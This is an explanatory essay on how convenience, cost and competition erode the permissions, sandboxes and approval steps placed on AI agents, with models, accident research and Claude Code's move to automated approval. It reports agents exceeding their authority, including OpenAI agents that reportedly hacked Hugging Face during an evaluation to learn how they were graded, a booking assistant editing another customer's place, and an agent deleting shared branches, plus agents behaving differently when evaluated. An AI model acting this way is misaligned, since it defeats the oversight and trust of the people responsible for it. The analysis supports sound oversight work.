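# Delegation creep: whether competition erodes the limits placed on AI agents

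## The claim that deployment choices limit AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or moving money. Most current agents consist of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, connected to memory, data sources and other software. If a chatbot drafts a refund letter, a person still decides whether to send it, but an agent with the right connections can send the letter and pay the refund.

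Firms and users set permissions and approval steps when they deploy an agent, and they can loosen both later. A permission is a rule about which systems and data an agent may use and which actions it may take. An approval step makes an action wait until a person allows it. Delegation creep is the gradual widening of an agent's permissions, or the removal of approval steps, without a deliberate decision about how much the agent should be allowed to do overall. It can happen even when there was a good reason for each change.

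In the debate over how dangerous AI is likely to become, one influential view is that it will remain an ordinary technology under human control, largely because people choose where and how to deploy it. If convenience, cost and competition lead people to loosen the limits they set on AI agents, that argument loses one of its main supports.

### The limits around one task

Suppose a software company finds that it charges some customers twice when they change plans mid-month. An engineer asks an agent to fix the bug. The agent has to read the billing code, reproduce the double charge, edit the code and run tests. The corrected code then has to be deployed and the customers refunded.

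The company can set limits at each of these stages. It can give the agent a code editor and a program for running tests, but no tool for issuing refunds. Microsoft's security guidance of July 2026 recommends a short, approved list of tools for every agent. The company can also restrict data, so that the agent sees a copy of the billing records without names or card numbers. Security engineers call this rule least privilege, which means that an agent gets only the access its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives an example of what happens without it. A company gives an agent write access to the whole file system so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider then asks it to install an update and also clean up the firewall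 logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

The company can also isolate the agent in a sandbox, a computing environment with no connection to the live payment system. If the company lets the agent issue refunds, it can cap them at, say, $50 a customer and $2,000 a day. It can require the engineer to read and approve the corrected code before it goes live. Microsoft advises requiring approval for deletions, data exports and changes to the agent's own privileges. Logs record what the agent did and on whose authority. A stop control should cancel the agent's credentials as well as close its window. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* also calls for a way to restore the last known safe state.

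These limits depend on human attention to different degrees. The sandbox and the spending cap work even when nobody is watching. The approval step works only if the engineer reads what is on the screen, and logs prevent nothing until somebody looks at them. A written instruction telling the agent not to handle refunds is weaker than any of these, and Microsoft warns against relying on instructions where a hard block is possible.

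One limit can also make another unnecessary. If an agent cannot reach the payment system, for example, nobody needs to approve its payments. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the manual page on approvals for its coding agent, Claude Code, distinguishes whether the agent asks before it acts from what an action can reach once it runs.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a general argument on limits of this sort in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They think people can and should stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

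Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, meaning what a system is able to do, from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They describe the usual fear about AI as having two steps. Rising capability gives AI systems more and more power, and that power then leads to a loss of human control. People who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, tend to be pessimistic about preventing the first step, so they concentrate on alignment, the effort to make even a very powerful system act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep rising and instead want to stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. In the billing example, a better model writes a better fix, but it still can't reach the payment system unless the company gives it a credential or leaves a hole in the sandbox.

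They put the point more briefly in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. Benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, they wrote, so individuals, firms and governments have many opportunities to shape them. They argued that many of the limits on an AI system's power do and should lie outside the system, so that it cannot escape them by improving its own design. They added that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard", which the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes.

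Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not rely on a person approving everything an agent does. They regard such approval as an extreme form of oversight with a very limited role. It gives up most of the benefit of automation, so in most settings they expect either that the reviewer will start approving actions without scrutiny or that the careful product will lose to a less safe one.

They rely on other methods. Audits test, before deployment and at intervals afterwards, whether a system does what its makers say. Monitoring tracks a running system so that a person can be called in when it departs from expected behaviour. Fail-safes put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers halt a system when it crosses a set threshold. They also include least privilege, which limits a system to the access it needs for its task, and designs that let people reverse what a system has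 done.

An Australian case from August 2026, described in GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), shows why reversibility is an important item on that list. Without approval, an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules permitted. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put that customer back. In response, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended keeping a person in the loop to review, approve and monitor agents' actions, which is close to the method Narayanan and Kapoor trust least. An attentive user might well have refused the change to the waiting list, but a booking system that let members edit only their own entries would have blocked it without anyone having to pay attention.

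Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that firms will have a reason to loosen these limits, since letting AI handle larger tasks from end to end will be "an ever-present temptation". But they argue that doing so makes systems harder to understand and control, which raises the risk of accidents, and that these risks will act as "a natural check against ceding too much control". They expect the limits to be kept in place mainly by market forces, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, with regulation in support.

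This prediction holds only if the firm that loosens a limit bears the consequences. The software company will bear them if its agent botches the billing fix, because customers will complain and leave. But the gym member who lost a place on the waiting list had no say in how someone else had set up an assistant. That harm is an externality, one that a firm's or user's choice imposes on others. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute past races to the bottom, in which each firm cut safety because its rivals did and all ended up worse off, to externalities. They count on regulation to make firms bear the consequences themselves, and cite self-driving cars as a recent industry in which the safer companies did better.

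The 2025 essay also explicitly excludes military AI from its argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) argued that the framework applies "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI systems that improve themselves.

### Four changes that people call creep

People use "creep" for several changes that have different remedies. In the simplest, an agent's permissions widen. In a common pattern that Microsoft describes, a team gives an agent read-only access because that is quick and seems to be enough for the job. Later the team wants the agent to repair the faults it finds, so it grants write access, usually more than it meant to, and moves on. If the access was meant to be temporary but nobody set an expiry date, it becomes permanent. When an agent is connected to email, files, support tickets and code,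 each connection may seem low-risk, but together they allow actions that nobody authorised as a whole.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a worse scenario. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and can then do everything the agent can, including approve payments. The scenario is invented and Microsoft gives no figures for its pattern, so both show how permissions could widen but give little evidence of how often they do.

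Removing an approval step, by contrast, doesn't change the agent's reach. The billing agent could always put its fix into service, but now it does so without waiting for the engineer. Claude Code has a setting that skips nearly all approval requests, although any outright prohibitions the user has written still apply. A milder setting lets the agent edit files in its working folder and leaves the engineer to review the changes later. Reviewing after the action instead of before does little harm when the engineer can restore the old file, but by the time the engineer reviews a refund, the money has already been sent.

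Nominal approval, in which an approval step remains in place but rarely stops a bad action, is harder to detect. A common cause is approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests repeat. The Social Science Research Council, in a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, lists four requirements for effective oversight of an agent: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, a sufficient view of its actions, meaningful control over it, and intervention in time. An engineer facing the sixtieth request of the day can still refuse it, but may have stopped looking at what the agent is doing. The settings are unchanged, and the log shows sixty approvals, just as it would for a careful reviewer. A low refusal rate is weak evidence of inattention, because a good agent proposes few actions that should be refused. To find out whether the engineer is still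 checking, the company would have to include some known bad actions among the requests and count how many the engineer catches.

With automated approval, software, often another AI model, checks actions in place of a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that this would be the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. A second model reviews actions before they run and can block them, so a check remains. It protects the company less than the engineer did only if it misses more. Software does not get bored, but it may misjudge what the company would object to. Anthropic cautions that the mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations. Narayanan and Kapoor include AI judges of proposed actions among their methods of control, so a shift from human to automated approval does not by itself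 count against their argument.

From outside, all four changes can look like a firm reasonably trusting a system more because it has improved. Suppose the engineer reviews 300 of the billing agent's fixes and finds two faults, both trivial. The company then drops approval for changes to test files and keeps it for any code that moves money. Another company chooses the same settings because its engineer was tired of approving changes. Only the first company knows that its agent is reliable enough for the extra freedom.

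The two differ in whether evidence was gathered before the change and whether the decision could have gone the other way. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate's July 2026 advice is to let autonomy increase only as confidence and assurance measures mature. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to behave this way anyway, and to demand reliable performance in less critical work before giving a system consequential decisions. A good record is limited evidence, though. Three hundred sound code fixes reveal little about how an agent would handle refunds. The Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may behave differently while being evaluated, in which case a record built under supervision would make the agent look better than it is.

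### A strong and a weak version

The claim that deployment choices limit agents can mean two things, and evidence that sinks one may leave the other untouched.

The strong version of the claim is that people will keep approving agents' individual actions, at least those with serious consequences. Official advice to keep a person in the loop assumes that people can sustain something like this. Evidence against this version would be approval steps that disappear or become a formality in work where mistakes are serious and hard to undo, without any improvement in the system to justify the change. A programmer who stops approving edits to a hobby project would be weak evidence. Evidence in its favour would be human sign-offs that have lasted for decades under pressure and still stop bad actions.

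The weak version is that some effective limit will survive, whether or not a person approves each action. The limit might be a narrow permission, a sandbox, a spending cap, monitoring that can halt the agent, or a legal rule. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on this version. If any limit counted as effective, the claim would be true by definition, because even a reckless company's agent lacks access to some systems. "Effective" therefore has to mean that the limit stops harmful actions, or reverses them in time, in the work the agent does.

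On this reading, it would count against the weak version if firms dropped human approval without an adequate replacement. It would also count against it if permissions kept growing through repeated failures without any rollback, in which people take back decision authority from the machine or cut its permissions after something goes wrong. Agents that broke through limits firms had seriously tried to enforce would be stronger evidence against it, because the deployer's choices would then not determine what the agents could do.

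Events in 2026 have cast some doubt on the weak version. During an evaluation, hundreds of agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. But they maintained that known methods of control would have prevented the attack, and that such behaviour had come to light while agents were still far from causing serious harm. If they are right about the methods, workable limits existed and OpenAI had not put them in place. That would weaken the weak version's claim about what firms will do when left to themselves, but not its technical claim. Kapoor and Narayanan now call for laws making AI companies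 liable for what their agents do, more investment in control, and standards for how the companies govern themselves.

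## Why convenience, cost and rivalry might wear limits down

A company that knows how to control an agent may still fail to do it. Rivals that skip the checks may undercut it, and its own staff may find the checks tedious. It may also loosen its limits so gradually that nobody notices how much they have changed. These causes often occur together, but they need different remedies. For example, a law that binds every firm can stop a race between competitors, but it can't ensure that bored reviewers read what they are supposed to check.

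### A model with two firms

Suppose two companies sell the same software service, and each requires an engineer to approve its agent's actions. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, and d the share of harmful actions that the engineer catches. A harmful action that goes through causes a loss of L. The company bears a share s of that loss, and customers and other outsiders bear the rest, an externalised cost. Reviewing an action costs the company c. Let g be the profit per action that the first company to drop review takes from the other by charging less or working faster.

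On average, review saves the company p × d × s × L per action. If the company drops review, it saves c. It also gains g from a rival that still reviews, or stops losing g to a rival that doesn't. It therefore keeps the approval step only if:

p × d × s × L > c + g

In an invented example, one action in 10,000 is harmful, the engineer catches half of the harmful ones, each one that gets through costs $100,000, and the company bears 40% of that. Review then saves the company $2 per action. It costs $1, for about a minute of an engineer's time at $60 an hour, and g is $1.50. The company drops review because the $2 it saves is less than the $2.50 total of the review cost and g. The table gives its profit per action, compared with when both companies keep review.

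| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps review | $0 | −$1.50 |
| Company drops review | +$0.50 | −$1.00 |

Whatever the rival does, the company is 50 cents better off without review. The rival faces the same choice, so both drop review, and each ends up $1 worse off than if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Outsiders lose more than either company, because review was preventing $5 of expected harm per action, $3 of which would have fallen on them.

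A company with no rival would have kept review, since the $2 it saves the company is more than the $1 it costs. With these numbers, competition changes the decision only if the company bears between 20% and 50% of the loss. Below 20%, the company would drop review even without a rival, and above 50% it would keep review despite the rival.

Full liability (s = 1) therefore reverses the result. Review now saves the company $5 per action, and a company that dropped it while its rival kept it would lose $2.50. But if the engineer gets tired and catches only a tenth of harmful actions, review saves just $1, and both companies drop it again, even under full liability. A company with no rival would only break even on it. Liability still gives a company a reason to prevent harm, but the company might sensibly spend the money on a better sandbox instead of a reviewer who rarely catches anything.

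Economists have reached similar results in more elaborate models. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), firms choose how much to spend on checking their agents. This spending rises with their liability and falls to the lowest feasible level as liability approaches zero. Firms may cause damage even when they know about it. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), every firm can see that automation reduces workers' incomes and therefore how much they spend, but competing firms still automate more than would be best for them jointly.

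*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which AI agents divert computing capacity from useful work to tasks that earn a high score. More diversion makes a loss that affects everyone more likely. Spending more on verification doesn't necessarily help. When all firms verify more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly restores the agents' incentive to divert. However, a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can raise welfare. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates implied fairly little diversion for now, so the case for coordination does not yet rest on a large estimated loss.

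The two-firm model is much simpler than a real market. It assumes that companies know p and d, which few do, and that they make the choice only once. Companies that compete for years might keep review as long as their rivals do. The size of g also has to be measured, and it depends partly on how much time agents lose while waiting for people.

### Why reviewers stop checking

Approval fatigue can set in even when a company has no competitors. Most of the requests an engineer sees are harmless, so reading one closely delays the work and almost always ends in approval anyway. With the invented numbers, an engineer who handles 60 requests each working day would meet a harmful one about every eight months. People also notice a prompt less the more often they see it, an effect psychologists call habituation. The engineer also has less incentive than the company to make sure requests are read closely,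 because the reading takes the engineer's time while any damage falls on the company.

Even an attentive reviewer may not have enough information to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) explains that approval requests often show a command without its effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves any code inside the script. Some users who face hundreds of requests in a session approve everything in advance, which was a factor in 80 of the 290 incident reports examined in the paper.

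For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely the practitioners checked an agent depended on time pressure, as well as on their trust in the agent and the importance of the task.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a related problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are poorly placed to do either. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice and a feel for what the plant is doing, which some operators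 came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to acquire.

Checking the machine's decisions is harder still. A company installs a computer to decide faster than a person can and take more into account, so the operator can't verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge called checking these decisions "an impossible task". Better machines make the problem worse, since operators who rarely step in may need the most training.

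Not all of this applies to AI agents. An approval step makes the agent wait, so an engineer can spend an hour reviewing a code change, whereas a plant operator may have only seconds to respond. The half-hour limit comes from studies of people watching for rare signals, and someone answering a stream of requests has more to do. But harmful requests are still rare, and an engineer who no longer writes code will still get worse at judging it.

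Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to judge each step, follow the agent's plan and foresee side effects while pursuing a goal of their own, which is tiring in the short run. In the long run, people who delegate the work lose the skill they need to judge it, and beginners may never acquire it. Catalini and colleagues have the same worry about firms, where fewer people will gain the experience to become senior reviewers if agents do the entry-level work. Fatigue and lost skill both lower d in the two-firm model, but rest only helps with fatigue.

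Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly use human feedback to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals will favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make mistakes harder to spot.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Much of their evidence on declining skills comes from other uses of AI and automation, such as writing essays with a chatbot. They present the feedback loop as a risk that nobody has yet demonstrated.

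They do not regard the decline as inevitable either. They suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, check related actions together, rotate between tasks and be tested with planted errors. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Planted errors may avoid this loss of trust if reviewers know some requests are tests.

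People do not always take the easy option. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

### How small steps add up

Work can become dangerous without anyone deciding to take more risk. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured the possible ways of doing a job as a space bounded by bankruptcy, unbearable workload and unsafe work. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy and staff find easier methods to avoid overload, and both pressures push the work toward the safety boundary. People also vary their methods from day to day and tend to keep the variations that save money or effort. Unless something counters these pressures, the work gradually approaches the point where accidents happen.

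Extra layers of protection make this movement hard to see, because removing one of several defences has no immediate effect. Suppose one team at a software company takes the billing agent out of its sandbox because an engineer approves every change, while another team drops approval for small changes because the agent runs in a sandbox. Each decision would be reasonable if the other team had left its defence alone. Rasmussen saw this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, Belgium. People in different parts of the operation had each tried to save money, and none could see the combined effect.

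Rasmussen thought safety campaigns could keep work away from the safety boundary only while they continued. A wider safety margin might not help much, since people would adapt and use it up. He thought the most promising remedy was to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. For an agent, this might mean showing each team all of the agent's permissions and the other defences the team relies on.

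Rasmussen drew heavily on accident investigations, which leave out organisations that drifted and then corrected themselves. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift in a computer simulation, which shows that the explanation is coherent, but not how common the drift is.

In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes a similar process at NASA in the years before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. Shuttle rocket boosters often came back damaged. Engineers first treated each case as a heightened risk, then analysed it, fixed what they took to be the cause and classified the risk as acceptable. Because most flights showed no damage, each case looked like an isolated fault.

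Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept as normal what they would once have treated as a warning. Senior staff depended on the engineers' assessments, so nobody above the engineers recognised the trend. After the disaster, two investigators who were not engineers compared all the launches and found that damage was related to cold weather. The same could happen with an agent if a company compares each new permission only with the previous one and takes the absence of accidents as proof that all the permissions were safe.

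The Challenger disaster is also a problem for the two-firm model, in which companies weigh costs against benefits. Vaughan found that managers had followed the safety rules and believed the launch was an acceptable risk, contrary to the usual explanation that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. Money and deadlines mattered mainly because they shaped what people regarded as normal. Vaughan therefore doubts that the threat of punishment is enough to control organisations, and cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, only two of which showed careful weighing of costs and benefits. If companies loosen their limits on agents in this way, greater liability will achieve less than the model predicts unless they also measure how often their agents go wrong.

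### Why permissions are easier to add than to remove

A missing permission stops work at once, so the person who needs it asks for it. Nobody asks to remove an unnecessary permission, because it causes no trouble until something misuses it. Removing it can also look reckless, since other work may have come to depend on it, and colleagues are more likely to blame the person who broke that work than the person who left an old permission in place.

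Approval requests can add to the imbalance. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that an "always allow" button reduces fatigue but silently widens what the agent can do without asking. One click can cover every later request of the same kind, while a refusal may cover only one attempt, and the agent can then try another route to the same result. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users rule out a whole approach, and that they not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. Expiry dates would also help, because someone would have to act to keep a permission rather than to remove it.

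### What pushes back

A company can learn from an accident that harmful actions are more likely, or more expensive, than it had assumed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to act as a natural check. It works best when harms are frequent, small and easy to trace, and companies learn more slowly from rare ones. In the invented example, the company could drop review, see nothing go wrong for six months and conclude that it had never needed review.

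Liability makes a company bear more of the loss its agents cause, but only up to what the company can pay. A small firm whose agent could cause $100 million of damage risks no more than its own bankruptcy.

Insurance can make the cost of a rare accident visible in advance. For example, if an agent causes $10 of expected loss per action without review and $5 with it, an insurer that could confirm the review could charge a fully liable company up to $5 less per action. A flat premium would hide that difference, because the company would pay the same with or without review.

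Insurers have not settled how to treat AI agents. Cyber insurers were changing their policies in response to agents, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Lucas reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (2026) that AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. An exclusion leaves the policyholder to bear the loss, which gives it more reason to be careful. But it also removes an outside party with a financial interest in checking the policyholder's controls, and if the policyholder can't pay, its victims go uncompensated.

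Customers can make g negative by choosing companies that keep review, but they need to know which companies do, and outsiders can't easily tell when approval is only nominal. Bainbridge expected the public to reject high-risk systems with no human component. Such pressure may do more to keep a person in the system than to ensure that the person checks anything.

Professional bodies and regulators can remove g by imposing the same requirement on every competitor. A professional body can also give the reviewer a personal stake, since an engineer who might lose a licence has more reason to read what they approve. But a rule that requires approval doesn't make the approval effective, and competition can weaken the overseers themselves. Rasmussen concluded from tanker and ferry accidents that competition in the depressed shipping market of the 1980s had neutralised insurers and national authorities,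 and that shipowners had influenced the societies that classified their vessels.

There are also some controls that no single company can impose alone. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, that once agents from different organisations interact, safety depends increasingly on shared rules and collective action.

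### Telling the causes apart

Rivalry, convenience and justified trust in the agent can all lead a company to remove the same approval step. If rivalry is the cause, companies are likely to drop the step soon after a competitor does, or when they are losing business to one. Firms with little competition are likely to keep it longer. Companies are also likely to support a rule that makes everyone keep the step, because both firms in the two-firm model do better under that rule.

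Convenience is likely to wear limits down even without competitors, as in a government office or a hobby project. The erosion is likely to be worst where approval requests are numerous and tedious, and to ease when a tool sends fewer and clearer ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall, or that fail to rise as an agent's actions become more complex.

If the trust is deserved, the agent's error rate should have fallen before the company loosened the limit. Suppose p in the example drops to one in 100,000. Review then prevents only 50 cents of harm per action and costs $1, so removing it is right even counting everyone's losses. The company should also bring review back if errors increase.

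*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in public software projects. As they gained experience, they approved more and commented less. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern better than trust alone. But better code would also attract fewer comments, and they had no direct measure of its quality, so approval records alone can't show whether the reviewers became less careful.

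A stronger test is to re-examine random samples of the agent's proposals from early and late in the period, including those reviewers approved. If reviewers miss a growing share of the harmful ones, their attention or skill has declined. If harmful proposals have become rarer and reviewers still catch the same share, at least some of the extra trust in the agent is justified.

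## Coding agents: how Claude Code stopped asking for approval by default

Programmers were the first large group to work with AI agents every day, so convenience and cost have had longer to affect approval steps in coding tools than almost anywhere else. Anthropic has published detailed figures on how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. The user types a request, and the agent reads and edits files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer that can be as harmless as listing the files in a folder or as destructive as wiping a disk.

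### From a prompt for every command to automated approval

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file edit and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes this default as deliberately conservative, but says it kept users from starting a large task and walking away. An option called "dangerously skip permissions" skipped nearly all of these requests. Anthropic advised against using it outside isolated environments, but some developers did so anyway.

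On 24 March 2026 the company introduced a third choice, auto mode, in which a second AI model approves or blocks the agent's actions. It began as a research preview only for customers on the Team plan, but by 10 July every user could turn it on.

The new default of 14 August covered only the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers, and developers who reach Claude through a cloud provider, kept the old default until 28 September. On that date, according to Claude Code's changelog, auto mode became the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps a week later for Pro, Max and Team customers. Automated approval had gone from a preview for one group of customers to the usual setting across most of the company's products in seven months.

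Administrators can keep manual approval or forbid auto mode altogether, and Claude Code still starts in manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law. Anthropic also moved some scripted runs, which have no user present, to auto mode on 29 September and back to manual mode on 16 October. In manual mode, an action that needs approval fails in these runs unless someone has allowed it in advance. Anthropic gave no reason for the reversal in the changelog, so it may not have been a response to a failure.

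Users who had already chosen another mode kept it, but many of them see a one-time prompt to switch. According to Anthropic's manual, a request to run a shell command can now include the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Choosing it approves the command and also stops most later requests, even if the user only wanted to approve that one command. Users can return to manual mode with a single key combination, but they have to remember to do so.

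### How the automated check works

The check starts with any rules the user or the company has written. Most edits to files in the project folder then go ahead without review. The user can inspect and undo them later with version control, software that keeps earlier copies of the code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that only the remaining actions, including most shell commands and anything that uses the network, go to the second model, called the classifier.

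The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve an action, or the web pages the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions. It has to judge whether the user authorised an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and it started deleting branches on the shared server. The classifier should block such deletions, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

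When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the program asks the user for approval again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. In the first version, repeated blocks ended an unattended run because there was no user to ask. According to the current manual, the program now refuses the action but lets the agent keep working.

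Auto mode weakens another check by nudging the agent to carry on instead of asking what the user meant. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) had described such questions as an important kind of oversight. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic has not reported how much auto mode reduces these questions.

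The design also trades some safety for convenience. Users make the same trade each time they click "approve" without reading the request, but Anthropic made it once for everybody. The classifier first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reconsiders, reasoning step by step. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions, the quick decision alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second stage cut that to 0.4%. But on a small set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user asked for, the second stage raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

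Anthropic has kept changing the rules since the launch. At first, the classifier's standard rules blocked the agent from sending code straight to the main branch, the version a whole team shares. They now allow this for the repository the agent is working in, unless the change breaks another rule. Anthropic has also added many prohibitions, for example on disabling security tests and on collecting passwords that belong to the host machine.

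More recent entries in Anthropic's changelog also show limits being both tightened and loosened. In September the company extended the classifier's review to some commands that had skipped it. In October it introduced "mods", add-ons that change how Claude Code behaves, which Claude can also write. The program at first asked the user before turning on a mod that Claude had written, but on 9 November Anthropic removed that question in auto mode. A user who accepted auto mode in August therefore had different limits by November without making any further decision. To find out whether the limits had become looser or tighter overall, that user would have to compare long lists of rules.

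### What users did while manual approval was the default

Users had been loosening their own limits on the agent long before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic's February study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%.

Growing trust is one explanation. Anthropic acknowledges another: manual approval was the default, so some users may have needed time to find the setting they had wanted all along. The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users, who may have been less patient with approval prompts from the beginning. Reaching 750 sessions between late September and mid-February meant starting about five a day.

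Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work that follows one message from the user. Anthropic interprets the increase as users switching from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when necessary. That is close to the kind of control that Narayanan and Kapoor favour.

The reasons for the interruptions make this less reassuring. Users interrupted to supply technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Other common reasons were that they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. None of the most common reasons was specifically about a dangerous action. Interrupting is a good way to correct an agent that has misunderstood the task, but users will rarely be quick enough to stop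 a deletion that takes a second.

When Claude Code still asked for approval, people nearly always gave it. They accepted 93% of requests at the time of Anthropic's first account of auto mode and 97% by August 2026. A high approval rate alone proves little, but users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. Some of these rejections were probably requests for revision, because the button for rejecting a plan also lets the user say what to change. Even so, they suggest that the same people who routinely approve single commands do read plans.

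This fits how people divide work with the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each user message led to around 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Approving every action would require most users to review details they have already chosen to leave to the agent.

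But some of those details matter a lot. Over the same seven months, the share of sessions spent mainly on operating software, such as deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. A mistake in a running system is more likely than a mistake in a draft to do harm before anyone restores the old version.

Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had also created a standing rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Few of these rules were narrow. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a program can run shell commands itself. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

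These figures are the clearest evidence of delegation creep in Claude Code. A user who is tired of approving test runs allows all Python programs, including any that delete a database. This can happen without pressure from competitors. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because constant approval requests were pushing its engineers towards turning off the checks entirely.

### An experiment with a planted dangerous command

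To find out whether people were still checking approval requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At some point in each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the command never ran.

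The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often one caught what the other missed, which is enough to complete the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the testers and the classifier would have caught 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it let through, so the commands it missed were also harder for people to catch. If that holds elsewhere, a person who reviews everything after the classifier would catch very little that the classifier missed.

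Testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as requests accumulated, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed level. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the timing of the test. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from the rest.

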